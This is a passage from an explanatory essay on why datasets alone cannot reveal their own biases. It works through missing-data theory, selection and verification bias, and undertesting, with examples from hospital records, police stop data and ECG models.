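Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested how mislabelling one group affects medical image classifiers. They relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, in eleven combinations of image collection and group. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a classifier had trouble identifying the group (an AUC below 0.9). The harm to the mislabelled group grew as the groups became easier to tell apart.

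The three worlds show that different processes can produce the same data. The same problem arises whenever a quantity is not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions do not together determine its value. Group B's true risk is not identifiable from the file without assumptions about how doctors diagnosed people and who was included in the records. Statisticians have proved similar results for missing values and selected samples.

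### When values are missing

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2021) describes a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which some students don't reveal their weight. If students accidentally lose their questionnaires, the values are missing completely at random. If teenagers of a certain age rebel and refuse to answer, whatever their weight, the values are "missing at random", which, despite its name, means that the gaps depend only on recorded facts. If obese students hide their weight out of embarrassment, the values are missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the hidden values.

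Suppose 60 out of 100 fifteen-year-olds answer, and 12 of the 60 are obese. If the rest are missing at random, about 8 of the other 40 are probably obese, for a total of about 20. But if obese students avoided the question, 28 of the 40 might be obese, for a total of 40. The completed questionnaires are the same in both cases.

In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that for any fitted model in which values are missing not at random, there is another that treats them as missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well.

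The proof splits the model in two. Let y_obs be the recorded values, y_mis the missing ones and r the pattern of gaps:

P(y_obs, y_mis, r) = P(y_obs, r) × P(y_mis | y_obs, r)

The observed data provide evidence only about P(y_obs, r). The other factor, P(y_mis | y_obs, r), describes the missing values and comes entirely from the model's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with P(y_mis | y_obs), so that the missing values don't depend on the pattern of gaps once the recorded values are known. This leaves the fit to the observed data unchanged but generally changes the predictions for the missing values.

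Researchers can still test one explanation against the other if they assume a mathematical form for the model, but the observed data can't fully justify that form. Even a strong assumption may not be enough. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) gives an example in which two explanations produce identical observed data, even though the complete data follow a normal distribution under both. In one, values are missing completely at random, and in the other, the gaps violate even a weakened version of missing at random.

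Molenberghs and colleagues applied their result to a survey from the month before Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia. The authorities would count not voting as a No, so the researchers wanted to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote Yes. Many people answered "don't know". The share is 69.4% if all the uncertain cases are counted as No and 90.4% if they are all counted as Yes.

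Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them reproduced the recorded answers perfectly but gave different predictions for the missing ones. When Molenberghs and colleagues converted those four into their missing-at-random counterparts, all four gave 89.2%, close to the actual vote of 88.5%. They take this as support for using missing at random as the main assumption in such analyses, which seems reasonable for similar surveys. However, the survey data could not have confirmed the estimate without the vote result.

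This theorem is about missing values, so it doesn't directly cover missed diagnoses, where the file contains a wrong value instead of a blank. The multiplication above shows the same thing for those cases.

### When people are missing

When a single value is missing, the dataset still has a row for that person. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, studied datasets from which whole people are missing. They found that a sample alone reveals the true risk for people with given inputs only if the ill and the healthy among them are equally likely to be in the sample.

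More exactly, let X be the inputs, Y the outcome and S = 1 mean that a person is in the sample. The target P(y | x) is recoverable under a causal diagram if any two distributions that fit the diagram and agree on the sample must also agree on P(y | x). Their theorem is that

P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if S ⊥ Y | X

where the right-hand side means that, according to the diagram, S and Y are independent among people with the same X. When this holds, P(y | x) equals P(y | x, S = 1) and needs no correction. When it fails, no method can recover the target without further assumptions.

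The proof includes an example in which half of all people have the outcome, whatever their inputs, and the sample includes a share α of those who have it and β of those who don't. The outcome rate in the sample is then α/(α + β). With group B's inclusion rates, α = 0.40 and β = 0.90, the rate is 31% instead of 50%. A population in which 31% have the outcome and everyone is equally likely to be included would produce the same sample.

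The theorem is a problem for auditors who rely on counting, because group sizes don't show whether the illness rates are right. If the hospital had recorded only 30% of group B, regardless of health, the group would look badly underrepresented, but its illness rate would be right apart from random error. In the world with missing patients, the rate is wrong even though the groups are the same size in the file.

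Some comparisons remain valid even when selection depends on the outcome. Medical researchers often recruit ill and healthy people separately. They can't use the resulting sample to estimate how common the illness is, but they can still estimate the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness in one group divided by the odds in another. The hospital's records would also give the correct odds ratio if they included the same share of A's ill people as of B's, and the same share of A's healthy people as of B's. But the inclusion rates differ between the groups, so the records give an odds ratio of 2.25 when the true one is 1.

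Causal questions are even harder to answer from a dataset because they can concern events that didn't happen, such as whether a pneumonia patient who went to intensive care would have survived at home. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, described in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), observational data alone almost never determine the answers to such questions.

These theorems don't show how common the problem is in practice. *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Fawkes, 2025) argues that selection bias is almost always present from the perspective of causal fairness, which treats discrimination as an effect of a person's group on outcomes. If so, most causal effects can't be identified from observational data alone. A hospital that only wants to predict disease may be in a better position, since it doesn't need to know the effect of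 belonging to a group.

### Would more data or more columns help?

More rows from the same process reduce only random error. With 1,000 rows for group B, an estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, and with 100,000 rows it is about 0.2 points. If the true risk is 20%, the larger dataset still gives an estimate near 10%, and the auditor only becomes more confident in it.

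Progress on selection bias tends to come from identifying which assumptions are needed. For example, *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the average effect of a treatment from a selected sample. The result still depends on assumptions about who gets the treatment and who enters the sample, though they are weaker than earlier ones.

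Extra columns are more useful. Suppose patients are missing from group B because some live far from the hospital, and the file has a column for distance:

| Where people in group B live | People | Actually ill | Rows in the file | Marked ill in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the hospital | 950 | 70 | 950 | 70 |
| Far away | 300 | 180 | 50 | 30 |

The file gives the correct illness rate in each area, 7.4% nearby and 60% far away. What it gets wrong is the mix, because people who live far away are 5% of the rows but 24% of the group. If the auditor gets the 24% from a census, the correction is easy:

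0.76 × 7.4% + 0.24 × 60% = 20%

This is an instance of another theorem from Bareinboim and colleagues. If C is a set of extra variables such that S ⊥ Y | C, X, and C and X are known for both the sample and the population, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x), summed over the values c

The correction takes the risk of illness in each area from the sample and the share of people living there from the census. The location column is not enough without the census, because a group of 1,000 people, only 50 of whom live far away, would produce the same rows. The correction also assumes that ill and healthy people from the same area are equally likely to be in the records.

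Sometimes an extra column can replace outside data. In an example from Mohan and Pearl, people's work experience affects their income, and their income affects whether they report it. Suppose 80% of the people who report a high income have long experience, compared with 30% of those who report a low one. Because reporting depends only on income, these percentages also hold for people who keep their income secret. If 50% of everyone in the file has long experience, the share p with a high income must satisfy

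0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5

so p is 40%, however few high earners reported their income. This is an impressive rescue, but it requires the assumption that experience affects reporting only through income. It also requires a row for everyone, which is exactly what the world with missing patients lacks.

Auditors also have to know what a column means. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes two situations in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution. In one, the best score combines a person's group with something like their driving record, which looks like profiling. In the other, the best score is the person's wealth, which directly affects whether they repay a loan. Even with the columns behind the scores, an auditor can't tell which situation applies without knowing what the columns stand for or how they are causally related. Neither score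 has a learned bias in the sense used here, because both are the best possible predictors of the outcome, but an auditor who wants to explain a gap faces the same difficulty.

### Causes that leave traces

Some explanations have consequences that an auditor can check. Suppose a file always gives people's age but sometimes lacks their cholesterol or blood pressure, and one explanation is that the gaps depend only on age. Then, among people of the same age whose cholesterol is known, those with missing blood pressure should have the same distribution of cholesterol values as those whose blood pressure is recorded. If they don't, the explanation is false.

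Mohan and Pearl prove that such a test exists if and only if at least two columns have gaps. This doesn't contradict Molenberghs and colleagues, because Mohan and Pearl use a stricter condition than the usual definition of missing at random. Their condition lets gaps depend only on columns that are complete for everyone, whereas the usual definition lets gaps depend on whichever values are recorded for each person.

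Passing the test doesn't prove that the gaps depend only on age. People with high cholesterol might avoid the cholesterol test, and the values that would reveal this are the missing ones. Mohan and Pearl show that a claim of this kind is untestable in general. With R_X for whether X is missing, no data can refute

X ⊥ R_X | Z, W, R_Z

where W stands for complete columns and Z for other columns with gaps. They conclude that no algorithm can always decide from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable. Their earlier work, *On the Testability of Models with Missing Data* (2014), found that almost all models of values missing not at random remain sensitive to the choice of assumptions.

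Selection can leave traces too. Imagine that the hospital's file includes age, that the two groups are in fact equally ill at every age, and that inclusion depends only on group and illness. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that the recorded odds must then satisfy

odds of illness in B at age x = α × odds of illness in A at age x

with the same α at every age. For the missing patients, α is 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. If an auditor found a ratio of 0.44 among young people and 0.9 among old people, they could reject this explanation. If the ratio were constant, selection could account for the whole difference between the groups, but so could a real difference in health.

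*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) finds a similar asymmetry in the famous dispute about whether Berkeley discriminated by sex. Assuming no confounding, the data can show unfairness if sex still predicts admission among otherwise comparable applicants, such as those applying to the same department. If a test finds no such link, the paper calls the question of fairness "undecidable".

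Bareinboim and colleagues likewise note that selection bias can be detected from observations in rare, special situations. These traces are why the argument's conclusion includes the word "always". An audit can expose some biases and rule out some explanations for the data, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same data. When several explanations remain, auditors can report that.

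### Knowing how the data were collected

Most auditors have information beyond the dataset. They may learn that doctors gave everyone in group B the same reliable test, which makes missed diagnoses unlikely. Or they may find a list of 1,250 people in group B whom the hospital serves and notice that 250 have no record.

Facts like these can settle the matter, and an auditor should use them. But the 2,000 rows are the same whether or not the doctors tested everyone, so the rows alone are not enough. The objection supports a broader kind of audit, which examines the dataset together with an account of how people produced it, such as a datasheet. The argument doesn't rule out success for this kind of audit, because identical rows produced in different ways can come with different accounts.

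A broader audit depends on the account being true and detailed enough. If the hospital's staff mistakenly believe they recorded everyone, they will write the same account whether patients are missing or B is healthier. Even the list of 1,250 people doesn't show how many of the missing 250 are ill. To find out, the hospital would have to contact and examine some of them.

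## Selection into the dataset

The 250 people in group B who have no record may have stayed away for many reasons. Some may have felt healthy, others may have been unable to pay, and a few may have gone to another hospital. What matters for the illness rate is whether those reasons had anything to do with the disease, even indirectly. (People who have a record but no outcome, such as patients whom nobody tested, raise a separate problem.)

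### Too few people or the wrong people

A group is under-represented if it makes up a smaller share of the data than of the population. Anyone who knows the makeup of the population can find this by counting. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024), a review of 116 studies, cites one such comparison. In the trials behind US approvals of cancer drugs from 2008 to 2018, Black and Hispanic patients made up a smaller share of participants than of cancer cases. The trial records cover only the participants, so the number of cancer cases has to come from another source.

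When inclusion is unrelated to health, the main problem is imprecision. If the true risk is 10%, an estimate from 50 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Adding more people from the same group will fix this. Researchers can also create this kind of gap in the data on purpose, by removing a whole group from a training set.

When selection depends on the outcome, however, the people in the dataset are a misleading guide to the people left out. The same is true when selection depends on a cause of the outcome, unless that cause is among the model's inputs. As with group B, adding more rows from the same source will not help.

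Perets and colleagues note that writers sometimes equate selection bias with under-representation or with "informative presence", where sicker patients have more recorded data than healthier ones. The terms are worth keeping apart because only under-representation shows up in a headcount.

### Berkson's patients

Berkson's point about hospital patients is clearest for a hospital that admits everyone with condition D, condition E or both, and nobody else. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 10% have D, 10% have E, and the two conditions are unrelated.

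| | With D | Without D | Share with D, everyone | Share with D, admitted patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With E | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Without E | 90 | 810 (not admitted) | 10% | 100% |

The hospital has 190 patients. Of the 100 with E, 10 have D. All 90 patients without E have D, since they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained on the admissions will therefore learn that E protects against D. For someone outside the hospital who doesn't have E, it will estimate a risk of 100% when the true risk is 10%.

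An alert auditor might notice that nobody in this file is free of both conditions and guess the admission rule. But the clue disappears if the hospital also admits some of the other 810 people, for whatever reason. If it admits a share b of them, then

share with D among patients without E = 90 / (90 + 810b)

This is 53% if b is one in ten, as in the town with the broken bones, and 18% if b is one half. It falls to the correct 10% only if the hospital admits everyone. When b is between zero and one, every combination of conditions appears in the file, and the false link looks just like a real protective effect.

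An auditor could detect the error from the admission rule and correct it using the value of b. An auditor who learned that the hospital had admitted one in ten of the people with neither condition could count each of those 81 patients ten times and get back to 10%. Data from a second hospital with the same admission rule would wrongly appear to confirm that E is protective.

### Who uses health care

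Most health records come from people who sought care, which depends on both their health and their access to a doctor:

illness → use of care ← insurance

Use of care is a collider here, so illness and insurance can be associated in the records even if they are unrelated in the population. Suppose a town has 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured people, and 100 in each group are ill. Insured people often come for check-ups, while uninsured people tend to come only when something is wrong.

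| | Ill people with a record | Healthy people with a record | Illness rate in the records | True illness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 90 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 11% | 10% |
| Uninsured | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% | 10% |

An auditor would find 810 insured patients and only 150 uninsured ones, and would rightly conclude that uninsured people are under-represented. Collecting more records of uninsured patients, or giving the existing ones more weight, would correct that imbalance but not the more serious problem, which is that uninsured patients come mainly when they are ill. If the new patients do the same, the estimate will stay near 40%.

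If the file has no column for insurance, the model may link the difference to a variable correlated with insurance, such as race or postcode. The direction of the error can also vary. Missing patients made group B look too healthy in the earlier example, but here they make uninsured people look too ill. An auditor who knows only that some people have poor access to care therefore can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down. A household survey that examined people whether or not they had seen a doctor would show which adjustment is right.

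Many studies show differences between groups of patients without showing that bias caused them. Perets and colleagues excluded 45 papers from their review for this reason.

### Rules for keeping records

Selection continues after the records exist, when engineers decide which ones to use. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, using a US collection of health records from the Covid-19 pandemic covering about 22 million patients. The task was to predict whether an adult with Covid-19 would die in the hospital, based on the first 48 hours of their stay.

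They identified four choices that a careful engineer could make either way:

- count someone as a case because of a positive laboratory test or because of a diagnostic code
- find hospital stays by searching the descriptions of visits or by using a ready-made variable
- accept a positive test from up to 7 days before admission or up to 10
- keep or drop records that lack an exact time of admission

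The combinations produced 16 datasets. Two more choices, about records without an identifier for the provider or the location, brought the number to 64. The researchers trained three kinds of model on each dataset and tested each model on its own dataset and on the others.

Across the 16 datasets, AUC for all patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, and the rule about admission times had the most influence. The datasets also differed in their patients' race, age and survival, so the rules selected for these characteristics as well as paperwork. Results varied more for some groups than for others. Across the 64 datasets, one type of model had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.86 for white patients and 0.50 to 0.97 for Asian patients.

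The exact figures deserve little weight. Haghighathoseini and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and small groups produce erratic scores. The highest AUC for all patients is lower across the 64 datasets (0.79) than across the 16, even though the 64 should include the 16. Because the test patients change along with the training patients, a higher score may only mean that the test was easier. The study is better evidence that these rules matter than of how much, and it doesn't try to identify the right dataset.

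A rule that drops records without an admission time, for example, is hard to detect afterwards. If some hospitals never submit the time, the rule removes all their patients, who may be poorer or more seriously ill than the rest. An auditor who checks the finished file will find no missing values in that column, so the file looks more complete than it did before. To find the problem, the auditor would need the number of records the engineers dropped, broken down by hospital, patient group and outcome.

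### Police records of stops

Police officers record the people they stop but not the people they see and leave alone. Researchers have used these records to ask whether officers use force more readily against Black and Hispanic people than against white people. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this comparison can hide discrimination if officers also discriminate when deciding whom to stop.

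Suppose officers see 1,000 minority people and 1,000 white people in similar circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing a serious crime, and officers stop all of them. Another 200 in each group are acting a little oddly, and officers stop only the minority people.

| | Minority | White |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for a serious crime | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 36 | 30 |
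| Stops for odd behaviour | 200 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 12 | 0 |
| Force per person stopped | 16% | 30% |
| Force per person seen | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Officers discriminated both in whom they stopped and in how they treated people who were committing serious crimes. Yet in the records, they used force almost twice as often against the white people they stopped as against the minority people they stopped. This is because officers stopped many minority people for trivial reasons and rarely used force in those stops, which lowered the minority average. A model trained on these records to estimate the risk of force for anyone the police see would wrongly rate white people as at higher risk than minority people.

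Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white, which is 200 out of 300 in this example. Then

effect of race on stopped minority people = difference in the records + ρ × rate of force against stopped white people

A share ρ of the stopped minority people would not have been stopped if they had been white, so officers would have used no force on them. Here ρ is ⅔, and the effect is (16% − 30%) + ⅔ × 30% = 6%, or 18 uses of force among 300 people. Six of these are extra uses of force in stops for serious crimes, and the other 12 happened in stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white.

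The records contain everything in the formula except ρ. Knox and colleagues show that the records are almost useless for finding ρ, because any value from 0 up to (but not including) 1 could have produced the same data. A researcher who simply compares rates of force implicitly assumes that ρ is zero.

Their corrections for New York rest on four assumptions:

- officers use force only on people they stop, and they record all those stops
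- officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would ignore a minority person
- force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory stops
- once the recorded facts are taken into account, officers meet minority and white people in comparable circumstances

The last assumption is the most demanding. Knox and colleagues argue only that other studies of such records also depend on it, not that it is true. The second assumption would fail if, for example, officers stopped white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods on suspicion of buying drugs. Dropping all stops for suspected drug deals gave similar results.

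They then re-analysed about 5 million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had studied earlier. For ρ, they used two other studies of New York stops. One implied that local arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black people. The other, which compared how often stops turned up evidence of a crime, implied a share of at least 34%. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies relied on police data and could share its faults.

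| Force due to race | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all uses of force against Black and Hispanic people | 10% | 39% |
| Times officers laid hands on Black or Hispanic people | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Black and Hispanic people handcuffed | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Hispanic people pushed against a wall, per 1,000 encounters | 2.4 | at least 22 |

An *Erratum* (2020) corrected the last figure, which the article originally gave as 26. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that some estimates for Black people used a ρ of 0.35 instead of the stated 0.32, which changes the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

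Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, reached a similar conclusion without the second and third assumptions. They estimated how many times higher the risk of force is for a Black person whom the police see than for a white person:

ratio of risks = ratio in the records × (odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that a person the police see is Black)

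In the example, with minority people in place of Black people, this gives 16/30 × (3 ÷ 1) = 1.6, which matches the ratio of the rates per person seen. In the New York records, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29. The corrected ratio was 13.6 when Zhao and colleagues used a population survey of the New York area to estimate whom the police see, and 32.3 when they used a national survey of contact with the police.

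This wide range shows how much depends on the outside data. Neither survey counted the people officers saw. The police often stop people far from home, which is why Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose. In the precinct that covers Central Park, for example, the census recorded only 25 residents. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also say they may have overestimated the effect of race, because they couldn't account for everything officers noticed about a person. The evidence that the uncorrected ratio is too low is much stronger than the evidence for any particular corrected value.

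### The dispute over the assumptions

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) think the problem is less general than Knox and colleagues suggest. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report on an arrested person and decides whether to press charges. The officer may have discriminated in making the arrest, but the arrest came before the prosecutor learned the person's race. A researcher can therefore ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same file differently if it had described someone of another race.

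The condition they need is "subset ignorability":

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, among arrested people

Here Z is the person's race as the prosecutor perceives it, Y(z) is the decision the prosecutor would make if the perceived race were z, and X is the other information the researcher has. The condition means that arrested people whose files look the same to the researcher would on average receive the same decisions if the prosecutor perceived them as the same race. It can fail if the prosecutor saw something that the researcher didn't.

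Gaebler and colleagues tested this in simulations with varying amounts of discrimination in arrests and charges. When the researcher had all the information the prosecutor had, the estimates of discrimination in charging were accurate, no matter how biased the arrests were. When the researcher lacked the officer's report, the estimates were too low, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

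Gaebler and colleagues also examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for the details of the cases, the rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the adjustment was adequate, race had little effect on these prosecutors' decisions. But the result doesn't show whether the arrests were fair or the officers' reports accurate, and Gaebler and colleagues don't claim that it does. Any bias in the case files would still carry over into the charging decisions, even if prosecutors treated every file alike.

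*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) is a reply to a paper whose early version said that concerns about this kind of selection "may be misplaced". Knox and colleagues argue that using records of stops and arrests can lead to severe underestimates of discrimination, and that prominent studies continue to ignore this.

Much of the disagreement is about which quantity to estimate. Suppose the police records in the example include the reason for each stop. A researcher can then compare the people stopped for serious crimes and find that officers used force against 36% of the minority people and 30% of the white people. This difference is evidence of discrimination in the use of force, as Gaebler and colleagues would expect, but it accounts for only 6 of the 18 uses of force that were due to race. The other 12 happened in the 200 stops for odd behaviour,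 which all involved minority people, so the records contain no white people for comparison. An auditor could not tell from the records whether officers had ignored white people who behaved the same way or had not met any.

If the reason for the stop is missing, the comparison does not reliably measure even discrimination in the use of force. It could also overstate how differently officers treat the minority and white people they stop, if people stopped for trivial reasons often resisted and met with more force than people caught committing serious crimes. It would still understate the total effect of race on the minority people who were stopped, because many of them would not have been stopped if they had been white.

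Gaebler and colleagues concede that the use of force is a hard case for their approach. The same officer usually decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, so there is no obvious point between the two decisions at which to imagine the person's race being different. The officer's suspicion may also affect both decisions, and Knox and colleagues doubt that written reports capture it reliably. For the New York data, Knox and colleagues' objection therefore seems stronger than Gaebler and colleagues' defence, but the defence is sound for prosecutors with complete files.

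The most useful missing information is a count of the people officers saw but did not stop. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars, then matching the licence plates to police records. If the four assumptions hold, the total numbers of minority and white people seen in comparable circumstances are enough to estimate the average effect of race on everyone the police see. In the example, officers see 1,000 people from each group, and the effect is 4.8% − 3.0%, or 1.8 percentage points. Even with this estimate, nobody could tell whether a particular stop was discriminatory.

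## Outcomes recorded only for some people

A dataset can include everyone and still lack the outcome for many of them. A court has a file on every defendant who asked for bail, but only those a judge released could miss their court date. Nobody knows whether the others would have missed theirs. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) calls such labels selective because earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Similarly, a bank learns about repayment only from people it lends to, and a hospital often learns about a disease only from people it tests.

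The gaps would do little harm if doctors chose whom to test at random, or relied only on facts in the file. But a doctor can also see how much pain a patient is in or how ill they look, as Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, point out. Of two patients with identical records, the doctor tests the one who looks worse. So in general

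P(ill | inputs, tested) ≠ P(ill | inputs, not tested)

A model trained on tested patients learns the probability of an outcome among tested patients with given inputs. A hospital that wants to use the model on everyone who comes in needs the probability among all patients with those inputs. That is the average of the probabilities for tested and untested patients, weighted by the share of patients in each group.

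### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and they met it decades ago when they tried to measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors need a biopsy to establish whether a man has the cancer, and they recommend one only if his PSA is above some threshold. A study of men who had biopsies will therefore include few of the cancers that the blood test missed.

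Suppose 1,000 men take the PSA blood test and 100 of them have cancer. Doctors biopsy everyone with a high PSA and a random tenth of the rest.

| | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| High PSA, biopsy | 80 | 90 |
| Low PSA, biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| Low PSA, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

The blood test's true sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 80%. Its true specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 90%. Among the men who had biopsies, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, in which sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low when only people who test positive get the definitive examination.

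The biopsies do give the right risk for each test result. Of the 83 men with a low PSA who had a biopsy, 2 (2.4%) had cancer, and the rate is the same among all 830 men with a low PSA. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes based a correction on this in 1983. Applying 2.4% to all 830 men gives 20 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 80 in 100.

The correction fails if doctors also use other information about the patient, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If doctors had chosen the 83 men because a physical examination worried them, and 10 had turned out to have cancer, the correction would have implied 100 cancers among the men with a low PSA and a sensitivity of only 44%. Even when doctors choose at random, the estimate here depends on just two men with cancer. If chance had produced four, the corrected sensitivity would have been 67%.

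Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### Leaving people out or recording them as healthy

The two common ways of handling untested people when training a model can produce opposite errors. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 200 who are ill, but doctors require stronger evidence of illness before testing people in group B.

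| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 400 | 200 |
| Ill people among those tested | 160 | 100 |
| Illness rate if engineers leave out untested people | 40% | 50% |
| Illness rate if engineers record untested people as healthy | 16% | 10% |
| True illness rate | 20% | 20% |

If the engineers leave out untested people, group B looks sicker than group A, because doctors tested only the most worrying cases in group B. If they record untested people as healthy, group B looks less sick than group A, because doctors missed half of the illness in group B and only a fifth in group A.

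An auditor can see the gaps if the engineers left missing outcomes blank. In this example, 60% of the outcomes are missing for group A and 80% for group B. The untested people could all be ill or all be healthy, as Balachandar and colleagues note, so the true rate of illness could be anywhere from 16% to 76% in group A and from 10% to 90% in group B. If the engineers instead filled the blanks with "healthy" and kept no record of who was tested, the file looks complete and the auditor has no reason to suspect that outcomes are missing.

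Counting missing outcomes across the whole dataset is not enough either. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes a simulation in which recorded outcomes become rarer for older patients, who are at higher risk, while the overall share of patients with a recorded outcome stays about the same.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies what happens when researchers record untested patients as healthy. This practice is common in models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because many definitions of sepsis rely on laboratory results. One reason for doing this is that a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the few people whom doctors test.

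Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use "undertesting" to mean that doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. A lower testing rate alone doesn't establish undertesting, since a healthier group may need fewer tests. Undertesting is therefore hard to find in a dataset, even if it includes testing rates, because comparing people at equal risk requires knowing the risk of those who were never tested.

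In their simulations, patients were ill if a score based on ten measurements reached 5. Doctors tested everyone in one group who reached that score but used a higher threshold, up to 7, for the other group. When the undertested group had more illness, raising its threshold widened the gap in the model's AUC between the groups. When the undertested group was healthier, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of its ill members. However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them correctly while greatly underestimating everyone's risk.

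Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also proved that undertesting causes no gap in AUC if the groups have the same inputs and the same risks, because the model then can't distinguish between them. A gap can appear if the same signs mean different things in different groups, as with heart attacks, which can look different in women and men. If doctors miss only the mildest cases, the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. If they judge women by the signs that matter in men, they will miss some severe cases too, and the model will learn to classify those women as healthy. Doctors who follow the model may then test women even less.

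How large are the differences in testing? Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, examined emergency visits at two US hospitals. They compared Black and white patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same urgency score. The results for the Boston hospital, which supplies a dataset that many researchers use to train models, were typical:

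| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage), after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Most of the difference in blood counts disappeared after matching, and the difference in troponin tests went the other way. Nurses might assign urgency scores unequally, but the results were similar without the scores. These gaps seem too small to produce anything like the errors in the example of groups A and B, but they could still matter for infections that doctors detect with blood cultures. If the missing cultures would have come back positive as often as the others, about 8% fewer infections would appear in the records of Black patients. The study couldn't measure how many infections doctors missed.

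Sometimes no test could have supplied the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal problem intervened. Researchers have often counted such patients as having a bad outcome, so a model trained on these labels largely learns to predict doctors' past decisions to withdraw or limit life support.

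The alternative is to train on the patients whose outcomes are known, but this leaves open how to treat the rest. Shen and colleagues had three to five experts estimate each remaining patient's chance of recovery. Models with similar AUCs on the known cases differed substantially in the probabilities they gave the uncertain ones. The experts' estimates are informed guesses, so they can't establish which model is right, but they reveal a disagreement that the usual accuracy figures don't show.

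### Heart tracings that look normal

Leaving out untested people can make a model rank people backwards, and can also make the estimates too high. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found this reversal in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to recognise acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

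To confirm the diagnosis, doctors use catheterisation, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries and look for blockages. Most patients in an emergency department never have it. The main dataset, from one US hospital, covered 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

Schubert and colleagues further trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients. The label was whether doctors opened or bypassed a blocked artery within ten days. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days.

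| Model | AUC for artery procedures, catheterised patients | AUC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 |

Among untested patients, ECGFlow did worse than guessing. Only 38% of the time did it score a patient who went on to have a cardiac event higher than one who didn't, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

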